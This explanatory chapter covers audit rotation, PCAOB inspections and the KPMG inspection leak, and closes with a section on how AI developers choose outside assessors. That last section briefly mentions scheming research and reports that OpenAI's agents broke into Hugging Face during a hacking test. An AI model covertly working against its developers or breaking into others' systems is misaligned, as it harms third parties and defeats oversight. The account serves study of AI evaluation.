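The company has had several new audit partners, but the same firm has collected the fees throughout. When Baker takes over in year 6, she shares the firm's interest in keeping the company as a client, and her colleagues would be unhappy if she lost it in her first year. She is also reluctant to reopen the accounts that Adams approved, because he belongs to the same firm and investors could sue it.

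A limit on the firm's own tenure would reduce the income at stake as the end approached. In the earlier example of a client that brings in $2 million a year above avoidable costs, an auditor expecting ten more years has about $12.3 million to lose, while one expecting one more year has $1.8 million to lose. In the final year, the auditor has no income from that client's future audits to lose.

### Why Congress did not require firm rotation

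Some witnesses at the Senate's hearings thought firm rotation was necessary to keep audits objective, while others expected it to disrupt companies and cost more than it was worth. Section 207 required the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to study the question. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) found that the 1,000 largest companies had kept the same auditor for 22 years on average. About a tenth had kept theirs for more than 50 years, and the average among those was more than 75.

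GAO surveyed accounting firms, finance chiefs and audit committee chairs. About 79 per cent of the larger accounting firms and the largest companies thought a new firm was more likely to miss something important in its early years. Most of those with a view said a firm needed at least two or three years to get to know a company well. Firm rotation could also make audits worse in a firm's last years with a client. About 59 per cent of the larger firms said they would probably move their most experienced people to other clients as their term neared its end, and most of these firms said this would increase the risk of a failed audit.

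GAO combined the most common answers to estimate the extra cost of a first year with a new firm. The table applies GAO's percentages to a company whose ordinary annual audit costs $100.

| First-year cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, including time spent learning about the company | $121.0 | $139.0 |
| Accounting firm's marketing (6% to 11% of the first-year fee) | $7.3 | $15.3 |
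| Company's cost of choosing a firm (1% to 14%) | $1.2 | $19.5 |
| Company's cost of helping the new auditors (11% to 39%) | $13.3 | $54.2 |
| Total | $142.8 | $228.0 |

First-year costs would therefore be 43 to 128 per cent above those of an ordinary year. When GAO used a weighted average of all the answers, the increase was 102 per cent. Because the increase would come only once per rotation, it would add an average of about 10 per cent to annual audit costs over a ten-year term. Audit fees at the large companies GAO checked averaged 0.04 per cent of operating costs, so a company with operating costs of $5 billion would pay about $200,000 a year on top of its usual $2 million. GAO warned that its calculation was only an illustration.

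The lack of choice among firms was a more serious problem. Of the audit committee chairs whose companies used one of the four largest firms, 94 per cent said they would not realistically consider a smaller one. A company in a specialised industry might have only three or four suitable firms to choose from. If the current firm had to leave and another was selling the company a service that auditors may not sell to companies they audit, one or two candidates would remain, and they would know they faced little competition.

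GAO concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent, and that the SEC and the PCAOB should first monitor how well the act's other reforms worked. It found the costs fairly certain but the benefits harder to predict. Most of its evidence, however, came from accounting firms, which did not want to give up their clients, and finance chiefs, who did not want to train new auditors. A critic complained in an open letter in Accounting Today that GAO's methods could only have led to the conclusions it reached. That is a little unfair, because GAO also interviewed investors, regulators and consumer advocates, most of whom opposed a rotation rule at that time. But hardly anyone in the country had worked under such a rule, so opinions about it are weak evidence either way.

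Andersen's collapse forced many companies to change auditors, so GAO could also compare companies that changed with those that did not. Among the 960 large companies it examined, those with a new auditor restated their accounts for error or fraud more often.

| Year | Restated, with a new auditor | Restated, with the same auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10.7% of 28 companies | 2.5% of 932 companies |
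| 2002 | 3.9% of 204 companies | 1.2% of 756 companies |

New auditors may have found errors that the old ones had missed. But the first percentage covers only three companies and the third only eight, and public filings often did not show who had found the error or whether the change of auditor came first. Andersen's former clients were also under unusual scrutiny in 2002. GAO rightly asked for more research before anyone treated these figures as evidence that rotation helps.

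### The PCAOB's proposal and the European rule

In August 2011 the PCAOB reopened the question in a concept release, a paper an agency publishes to gather comments before deciding whether to propose a rule. PCAOB inspectors kept finding auditors who had accepted management's explanations too easily, and the board asked whether a limit of perhaps ten years or more on each firm's tenure would help. It acknowledged, however, that a preliminary analysis had found no correlation between how long a firm had audited a company and how many problems inspectors found in the audit.

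The PCAOB received more than 600 comment letters, mostly from opponents of mandatory firm rotation, who repeated the objections GAO had recorded. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill that would have prohibited the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The Senate never passed it, but the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, said early in 2014 that the board no longer had an active project on the subject. Since 2017 the PCAOB has instead required auditors to state in their reports the year in which they began auditing the company, so investors can see how long the relationship has lasted.

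The European Union adopted firm rotation in 2014, in the same regulation that capped fees for other services. The rule covers listed companies, banks and insurers, and it took effect in June 2016.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | Five years on, five off | Seven years on, three off |
| Audit firm | No limit | Ten years, then four off |
| Extensions for the firm | Not applicable | Up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly |

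Member states decide whether to allow the extensions and can set shorter limits. The European Commission had first proposed a limit of six years. With an extension, a firm may audit a company for two decades, close to the average GAO found in the United States, which had no limit. The rule still ended some very long relationships. Barclays moved to KPMG in 2017 after PwC and its predecessors had audited the bank for about 120 years.

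Andersen had audited Enron since the mid-1980s. A strict ten-year limit would have removed it before the Chewco deal of 1997, whereas the European limit with an extension might have let it stay until Enron collapsed. We cannot know whether a new firm would have refused the Raptors. That firm would have been earlier in its term, with many years of Enron's fees still to come.

Several countries had tried firm rotation before the EU did. GAO's survey of foreign regulators found it in Italy and Brazil, and for local banks in Singapore. Spain and Canada had dropped it. The reasons regulators gave included its cost and that it had already achieved its aim of increasing competition for audits.

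### Why voluntary changes are misleading

Most studies found that accounts improved over an audit firm's early years with a company, although one might expect them to get worse if familiarity ruined audits. Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds (2002) found that companies in their second or third year with an audit firm had larger unexpected accruals, a sign that managers may have adjusted profits, than companies that had kept their firm for four to eight years. Companies that had kept their firm for nine years or more did no worse than that second group. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with others. They found that fraud was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a company, and found no increase when tenure was long.

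Larry Davis, Billy Soo and Greg Trompeter (2009) found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that had been with their auditor for a very short or very long time were more likely to use accruals to meet profit forecasts. The pattern disappeared after the Act.

Nearly all these companies had changed auditors by choice, or because their auditors had resigned. A company may dismiss a firm for objecting to its accounts, and a careful firm may leave a client it does not trust. Struggling companies therefore change auditors more often, and their accounts would be more likely to be wrong whoever audited them. In this invented example of 1,000 companies, a change of auditor has no effect at all:

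| | Changed auditor | Kept auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled companies (20% have a misstatement) | 100 | 100 |
| Sound companies (2.5% have a misstatement) | 80 | 720 |
| Companies with a misstatement | 22 | 38 |
| Share with a misstatement | 12% | 5% |

A researcher who couldn't tell troubled companies from sound ones might conclude that new auditors more than double the risk. Researchers adjust for size, losses and growth, but they can't observe everything an auditor knew when it resigned. A rule that forces every company to change auditors after a set period would bring new firms to sound and troubled companies alike, and would give the outgoing and incoming firms years to prepare. The early-tenure studies give reason to worry about auditors who are new to a company, but they can't show how well a planned handover would work.

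Andersen's clients had to change auditors, though they could choose their new firm. Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Grein and Brian Rountree (2007) studied 407 of them. Some followed their old audit team to its new firm. Those that broke with the team completely did not have significantly better accounts. This is better evidence on forced changes than the tenure studies provide, though a hurried change after a scandal may work differently from a scheduled one.

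### What happened when partners had to leave

China requires audit partners to rotate, and researchers there can see the profit a company reported to its auditors before the audit, which usually stays private. Comparing it with the published figure shows whether the auditors made the company correct its accounts. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used these adjustments and found that auditors required corrections more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

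The increases suggest that new partners notice things their predecessors let pass in the first year, and that partners are more careful in their last year because somebody else is about to read their files. Adjustments are a much more direct measure than accruals because they record what the auditors changed. However, the improvement was limited to the years around the handover, and a new partner may change a defensible estimate simply because she would have chosen another.

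The length of the absence also matters. In China, partners may return after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* examined which ones did. Companies that had larger corrections just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back, and the returning partners tended to treat them more favourably. A company that dislikes a strict new partner can therefore wait for the old one to return. This is harder in the US, where the lead partner must stay away for five years, although other partners must stay away for only two. According to CUHK Business School, close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors have also raised doubts about rotation in China.

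In the United States, Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans (2017) identified partner changes from companies' published correspondence with the SEC, which often named the audit partner. After a change, companies became more likely to discover and announce errors in past accounts, apparently with the new partner's help, but no less likely to publish new errors. Companies also became more cautious about counting on future tax savings, an area where auditors rely heavily on management's forecasts.

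Gipper, Hail and Leuz had much better data for *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), because the PCAOB gave them access to its confidential records. Their sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes from 2008 to 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found that audit quality did not decline on average as partners approached the end of their terms, and they found little sign that it improved under their successors.

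After a rotation the auditors worked more hours for lower fees, and both changes reversed as the new partner settled in. The audit firms therefore seem to have borne much of the cost of the handover. They also had new partners shadow the old ones before taking over. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the company, but it may weaken the benefit of a fresh look because the new partner first learns about the company from the old one. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) found that changes of audit firm and early departures of partners were more disruptive than scheduled rotations.

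The study is good evidence that quality does not fall between a partner's first and fifth years. It can't show what would happen in a fifteenth year, because no lead partner in the sample was allowed to stay that long. Perhaps familiarity does little harm, or perhaps the limit removes partners before it can. The results from China and the SEC correspondence suggest that new partners bring some benefit, but probably a modest and temporary one.

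### Firm rotation in Italy

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. For most of that time, an auditor's term lasted three years and could be renewed twice, for a maximum of nine years. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) used this arrangement to test whether auditors behave differently in the third term, when they can no longer be reappointed. They found that clients' accounts were more conservative in that term, which fits the argument that expected future income makes auditors lenient. By then the auditors also knew their clients better, so the comparison does not completely separate the effect of losing future income from the effect of knowing the client.

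Cameran, with Jere Francis, Antonio Marra and Angela Pettinicchio (2015), examined the costs. Outgoing firms charged about 7 per cent more than normal in their last year and did not cut their hours. New firms worked about 17 per cent more hours in their first year and charged about 16 per cent less, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees in later years. The quality of clients' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The first-year increase in hours was smaller than the increase in audit costs that GAO's respondents had predicted, but quality was lower in the early years, as they had feared.

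The evidence from Italy therefore gives some support to each side. Auditors may become stricter when they can't be reappointed, but each new firm first has to learn about the company. With a ten-year limit, companies would go through that learning period less often than with a five-year limit, but the firm would have an interest in pleasing the client for longer.

### What each kind of rotation changes

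| | New partner, same firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the client's managers | Reduced, if the old partner stays away | Reduced |
| Reluctance to correct past opinions | Partly reduced, since the firm is still liable for them | Largely removed |
| The firm's interest in keeping the audit | Unchanged | Falls towards the end of the term, then starts again with the next firm |
| The client's power to choose and dismiss | Unchanged | Unchanged during the term |
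| Knowledge of the company | Mostly kept | Much of it lost at first |

Partner rotation is a cheap way to limit familiarity, and the evidence gives little reason to think it harms audits. It hardly affects the threat from payment. Firm rotation reduces that threat only near the end of a term, and even then, as some of the people GAO interviewed expected, a firm may hope to sell the company the consulting it could not sell while auditing it. The four largest firms also train their staff and plan their audits in similar ways, so a new firm may make the same mistakes as the old one.

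A maximum term also doesn't protect an auditor from dismissal before the term ends. That protection would require the company to guarantee a minimum term, as Moore and his colleagues had proposed. GAO asked about a multiyear contract that only the auditor could end. Most of the large companies and their audit committee chairs, who would have lost the power to dismiss the auditor, said it would have no benefit.

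## Inspecting the auditors

A partner can obey every rule on fees, consulting and rotation and still accept whatever the client tells him, so somebody has to read his files. Until 2002, reviewers from other accounting firms did this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the job to the PCAOB.

### What replaced peer review

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that Congress created and gave legal powers. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a listed company. The PCAOB sets the standards for these audits, inspects the firms and disciplines those that break the rules. Since 2010 it has also overseen the auditors of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. Its main features correct weaknesses of peer review:

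| Peer review | PCAOB |
|---|---|
| The firm under review chose and paid its reviewer | The PCAOB sends its own salaried inspectors, whom the firm cannot choose or refuse |
| Reviewers knew that other firms would review them in turn | Inspectors work for a body that performs no audits, so no firm can return a favour |
| The profession wrote its own auditing standards | The PCAOB writes them and the SEC approves them |
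| The supervising board could not punish a firm | The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies |
| Accounting firms funded the supervising board | Listed companies and broker-dealers pay a compulsory fee |

The 2002 act allowed the PCAOB to fine a firm up to $2 million, or up to $15 million for intentional or reckless misconduct. The board can also suspend a firm that refuses to hand over documents or to let its staff testify.

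In January the SEC (2026) set the year's fee at $306 million. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of it and broker-dealers pay the rest. A company owes its share whichever firm audits it and whatever the inspectors find, so it cannot use the fee to reward a lenient inspector. The fee covers the oversight but not the audit itself.

Congress kept the PCAOB independent of the accounting firms largely by placing it under the SEC. The SEC appoints the five board members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, approves the budget and rules, and hears appeals against penalties. Exactly two members must be certified public accountants, so accountants can't form a majority. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress had protected the members too strongly from dismissal. It struck down that protection and left the rest of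 the PCAOB intact, so the SEC can now remove a member without proving misconduct.

### One inspection from start to finish

Section 104 of the act, in the US Code as *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* (2019), requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. KPMG audits more than 100, so the PCAOB inspects it every year. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes what inspectors found in 2025, when they examined audits of accounts that mostly covered 2024.

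The inspectors reviewed 64 KPMG audits. They chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a separate team that studies current problems, such as the use of offshore staff for audit work, chose the other four. KPMG had no say in the selection. The firm told inspectors about possible breaches of the independence rules at 17 companies, which it said made up about 2 per cent of its audits of listed companies. That implies a total of roughly 700 to 1,100 such audits, so the inspectors reviewed about 6 to 9 per cent of them.

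The inspectors read the working papers on selected parts of each audit, most often revenue, and questioned the staff who had done the work, but did not repeat the audit. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors who suspect a problem first discuss it with the firm and may read more papers. If they are still not satisfied, they describe the problem on a comment form, and the firm can answer in writing.

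The PCAOB concluded that in eight audits KPMG had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. One client, a financial company, held customers' assets that were protected by passwords stored on mobile devices. KPMG had not tested any controls against the loss or misuse of those devices, and it did not check that the company could use them until after the year had ended. At a consumer goods company, KPMG had not tested any controls over whether some of the inventory existed.

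In another of the eight, the company had hired a specialist to help value some assets. KPMG read the specialist's memo and compared some assumptions with the company's own policy, but did not properly evaluate whether the main assumptions were reasonable. This was KPMG's first audit of the company, so a partner growing too close to the client over the years can't explain the failure. Three of the eight were first audits, which fits the worry that a new firm misses things while it learns about a client, though three cases are too few to prove it.

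The inspectors also checked independence directly. They found one company whose audit committee had not approved certain services in advance. In four of the 61 audits where they checked, KPMG had not made sure that everyone working on the audit met the independence rules. KPMG itself reported 19 breaches, seven of which involved investments in audit clients. It decided that none of them had impaired its objectivity, and the PCAOB published that conclusion without endorsing it.

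The firm then receives a draft report and has 30 days to respond. The board may revise the draft, and it attaches the firm's response to the final report, minus anything confidential. A firm that still disagrees can ask the SEC to review the findings, but under the act it can't appeal the SEC's decision in court. The KPMG report is dated 21 May 2026, and the PCAOB published it on 13 August, about a year and a half after KPMG signed most of the audits. The companies appear in it as "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, so investors can't tell whether a company they've invested in is among them.

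Any criticism of the firm's quality control goes into a second part of the inspection report, which the PCAOB keeps private if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Quality control includes how a firm pays and promotes its partners, which is the area where an inspection of Andersen's Houston office would have been most revealing. This privacy gives firms a strong reason to fix their problems quickly, but it also means that companies may choose an auditor without knowing about them. The PCAOB has carried out its threat to publish, releasing further parts of two older reports in 2026 because the firms had missed the deadline (PCAOB, 2026).

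Under this system, inspectors would have visited Andersen every year and would probably have picked its Enron audit because of the risk. They could have asked about JEDI's payment to Chewco, which was in Andersen's papers. But inspectors have no direct access to a company's managers or books, so they could not have asked Enron for the agreement about the collateral. They would have found more in the files on the Raptors, which Andersen had helped to design. Even so, at the current pace, the public report on the 2000 audit would have appeared in the second half of 2002, months after Enron's bankruptcy.

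### What the deficiency rates measure

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with deficiencies at the six largest firms. The four largest, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
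|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB found problems in 39 per cent of audits across all the firms it inspected in 2024, down from nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

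These rates measure deficient audits, not false accounts. If auditors failed to check that a warehouse held any stock, their audit was deficient, even though the warehouse may well have been full. None of KPMG's eight deficient audits in 2025 fell into the PCAOB's category for incorrect opinions, in which a company restates its accounts or the auditor withdraws or revises its opinion on the controls. In each of the two previous years, one company corrected a past misstatement in connection with the inspection. The rates can also miss false accounts, since inspectors would probably not notice a forged contract in a well-documented audit file.

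Nor do the rates show how often a firm's audits fall short, because the PCAOB looks mainly at the risky ones. KPMG's reports make it possible to separate the two kinds of selection:

| KPMG audits, 2023 to 2025 | Inspected | Deficient | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for risk | 139 | 31 | 22% |
| Chosen at random or by the special team | 47 | 5 | 11% |
| All | 186 | 36 | 19% |

If only half of the 186 had been chosen for risk, the same two rates would have put KPMG's overall rate at about 16 or 17 per cent without any change in its work. The second rate is very uncertain because it is based on only five deficient audits, four of them from 2023. The PCAOB also changes the mix of companies and topics it inspects from year to year, and warns readers not to assume that rates are comparable over time or between firms.

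People compare firms' deficiency rates anyway. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that they found trends in the rates, and comparisons with other firms, particularly useful. The chairs have few other figures to use, but a single year's rate can mislead them. PwC's rate fell from 30 per cent in 2019 to 1.9 per cent in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*, and by 2023 it was back up to 18 per cent.

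### What inspection changed

Deficiency rates come from the inspectors themselves, so researchers have looked for other evidence that inspection works. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether investors trusted companies' profits more once the PCAOB had begun inspecting their auditors. They reasoned that a surprise in reported profits should move the share price more if investors believe the figures. They estimated

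share price reaction = constant + response coefficient × earnings surprise,

where the reaction covers the three days around the announcement, after allowing for movements in the wider market, and the surprise is the gap between profit per share and analysts' median forecast.

Suppose a share costs $50 and profit beats the forecast by 50 cents a share, or 1 per cent of the price. With a response coefficient of 2, the share rises by 2 per cent, to $51. With a coefficient one-fifth higher, it rises by 2.4 per cent, to $51.20.

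Share prices might have become more responsive after 2002 for many reasons, so the researchers needed companies that inspection had not yet reached. The PCAOB began with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003. Full inspections of all the large US firms followed in 2004, and inspectors worked through the small ones over three years. For the large firms, the comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States whose foreign auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. For the small firms, the researchers compared those inspected early with those still waiting. In both cases

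effect = change in the coefficient for inspected auditors' clients − change for the comparison group.

The coefficient rose by almost 20 per cent for clients of the large firms, and significantly for clients of the small ones too. The effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's new audits of internal controls, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most need to show that their accounts could be trusted. Both findings count against the main rival explanation, that other parts of the act or the shock of Enron made accounts more believable. The results for small firms are even harder to attribute to other parts of the act, because little else in it took effect when inspectors reached those firms.

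The study measures what investors believed, which may differ from how good the audits were. It covers the whole new system, so it can't separate the effect of inspections from the effects of new standards and penalties, and it doesn't weigh the benefits against the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had been an adviser to it, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

The PCAOB must inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. He found no difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in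 clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their profits. The pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

The three measures all moved in the direction expected from stricter auditors, though governments that kept inspectors out may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits. An auditor who fears criticism may also issue undeserved warnings. China was the most important country to refuse inspections. In 2020 Congress threatened to stop trading in companies whose auditors remained closed to inspection, and the PCAOB announced in December 2022 that it had gained full access in China.

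Many auditors complain that inspection mostly produces paperwork. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tested this on audits of companies' controls. There were good reasons to expect no improvement. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so a firm may treat each criticism as a problem with one client. A firm that improves its work also has to charge more and tell more clients that their controls are inadequate. Companies are more likely to dismiss an auditor for either, so their power to hire and fire auditors also discourages the improvements inspectors want.

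DeFond and Lennox found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies at a firm, its auditors issued more critical opinions on clients' controls, including those of clients whose accounts did turn out to contain errors. Audits seem to have improved, though fees also rose. The inspectors had criticised how the auditors worked, but DeFond and Lennox note that none of the deficiencies in the sample involved an auditor who had failed to identify or report an existing serious weakness.

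Inspection can also misdirect auditors' effort. In Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, the accounting scholar Daniel Aobdia warns that when inspectors find no mistakes, a firm may conclude that it can do less work. Experimental evidence also suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors work harder on risky clients but judge low-risk clients less well, apparently because it makes them anxious. Auditors who expect inspectors to pick the risky audits may neglect the rest. Inspectors also select some audits at random, but too few to change that much (KPMG had only 12 in 2025).

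### The leak to KPMG

Inspections, like the back-checks in Gujarat, deter careless auditors only if the auditors cannot tell which work the inspectors will pick. Between 2015 and 2017, some partners at KPMG knew in advance which audits would be inspected.

KPMG had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. A second PCAOB employee followed him to the firm. In 2016 and 2017 a third employee, who still worked at the PCAOB and later sought a job at KPMG, passed on the new lists. At the time, auditors had 45 days after signing an opinion to finish assembling their files, and in 2016 KPMG used this time to go back over audits it knew the inspectors had chosen.

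The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner reported that she had learned in advance that inspectors had picked her client. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed several partners, including the head of its US audit practice. Federal prosecutors charged six people in 2018. The following year KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leaked lists and auditors' cheating on training exams.

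A firm with the list of audits to be inspected could improve its results by tidying only those files, perhaps one in 13. Its deficiency rate would then be a poor measure of its ordinary work. The PCAOB apparently did not detect the leak on its own, so its inspection results would have kept misleading the public if the partner had not reported it.

The PCAOB employees had much the same conflict of interest as an auditor who hopes to become a client's finance chief. This conflict is hard to remove because inspectors need experience of large audits, and people with that experience come from the largest firms and can expect to earn more by going back. A long ban on returning would protect the inspections but make inspectors harder to recruit. The leak shows that a body can be financially independent of the firms and still employ people who want to work for them, but it doesn't show that inspectors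 generally went easy on firms they hoped to join.

### The PCAOB since 2025

The PCAOB's dependence on the SEC mattered less while the SEC wanted strict inspections. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision.

The SEC then used its existing powers to change the PCAOB. On 22 January 2026 it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent. Eight days later the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Only George Botic, who had been acting chairman, stayed on. Logothetis had spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019.

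The new board began to reconsider much of its predecessors' work. In its first open meeting, it asked for comments on how it should inspect firms and what it should publish (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). It is considering inspections that focus more on a firm's quality control and less on individual audits. On 9 June it proposed to rescind parts of a quality-control standard that the previous board had adopted in 2024. One of those parts would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026). In early October the board revised its agendas for standards, research and rules, after its first request for public comment on standard-setting (Bramwell, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*, 2026).

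The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the PCAOB has great authority over audit firms and may burden businesses excessively. He says the board's fee is in effect a tax on public companies. Logothetis wants quality-control rules that fit each firm's own risks and come closer to the international standard. Some scholars complained much earlier. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett cite a 2009 article that called the inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional".

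This criticism has some merit. Inspectors spend much of their effort on how auditors test and document controls, and few of the deficiencies they report lead to a correction in a company's accounts. Firms pass on the cost of the extra work in higher fees. But inspectors can't examine a company's books, so they prove few errors partly because of how Congress designed inspections. And if auditors do better work because they expect an inspection, the errors they prevent will not appear in any report. The outside expert would also have been a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the firm would have appointed that person, much as it once chose its peer reviewer.

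The case that the SEC is weakening the PCAOB rests largely on the latest deficiency rates. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, makes this case in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The Big Four's combined rate was 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. He calculates that the 2025 rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, and he puts the odds that chance alone could explain the drop at 1 in 6,000.

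That calculation rules out luck only if the PCAOB inspected similar audits in both years, and it doesn't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Kramer therefore also looks at the dates of the four firms' reports, which had all been the same a year earlier. This time the board dated KPMG's and Deloitte's reports 21 May, PwC's three weeks later and EY's 22 July. He suspects that firms persuaded the board or, less probably, the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. He acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret.

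Other evidence favours the firms. In September 2025, four months before the SEC named the new board, Botic said that early results from that year's inspections already showed lower deficiency rates, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). EY told Ho and Flook that its results came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates were also very low in 2020, when Deloitte's was 4 per cent and PwC's fell to 1.9. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because investor advocates thought the board of that time was too soft on the firms, and the SEC removed its chairman in 2021.

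The audits probably improved somewhat, since the rates had begun to fall under the previous board and fell at all six firms. The published reports don't show whether the audits improved as much as the 2025 figures suggest. A larger random sample would help, because it wouldn't be affected by changes in which risky audits the inspectors picked. Restatements will provide another test, but companies often take years to discover errors.

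Even if nobody removed a finding improperly, the PCAOB has a problem with independence in appearance. Its chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, all used to work at EY, which had the largest fall among the Big Four. Hohl can decide firms' requests for SEC review of findings. Kramer thinks the PCAOB's ethics rules may have required the chairman and his chief of staff to stay out of any challenge by EY, but he finds the rules unclear, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether the three men stayed out. An auditor with comparable ties to a client would at least have to explain them to the audit committee.

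Those committees could settle part of the question, because the law bars the PCAOB, but not the audit firms, from revealing what its draft reports contained. Any company that a Big Four firm audits can ask that firm which findings were removed before publication and who asked for their removal.

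## How AI developers choose and pay their assessors

No US federal body like the PCAOB registers the outside assessors who examine AI models or reads their files. Each developer chooses its own assessors and decides what to show them. This looks much like the arrangement in accounting, where the client pays the auditor, except that some of the best-known AI assessors refuse a fee. Even those assessors depend on the developer for access.

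The most detailed public example is a set of agreements that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to work inside the company as embedded assessors.

### Testing outputs and examining internals

Most outside testing of AI models has relied on their outputs. An assessor gives the model questions or tasks and judges the responses, without needing to know how the developer trained it. A developer can also provide much more:

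| What the assessor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Testing whether the model does something harmful or dishonest |
| Raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem | Reading the steps that came before an answer |
| Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training | Finding out when a behaviour appeared |
| Training and monitoring records | Seeing what training rewarded and what the developer's own monitors flagged |
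| Weights and activations | Studying the computation that produced an answer |

Strictly, only the weights and activations are model internals. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the numbers the model computes from them as it handles a prompt. A chain of thought is text the model produces, even if customers never see it in full.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anyone who can copy the weights can steal the model, and details of its training would help competitors. But an assessor with little access or time may miss a great deal. Some outside reviewers have had no access before a model's release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 working days.

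OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI says these groups examined GPT-5 for risks such as hacking and scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the large AI developers, describes its members' practice in a report on outside assessments. The Forum leaves each developer to decide when assessors examine its own models, and how closely, based on what is most likely to give useful results.

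Assessors can refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its work on models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. An auditor may also decline, but a listed company needs an audit opinion, whereas Anthropic could release its model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

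In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They acknowledged that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

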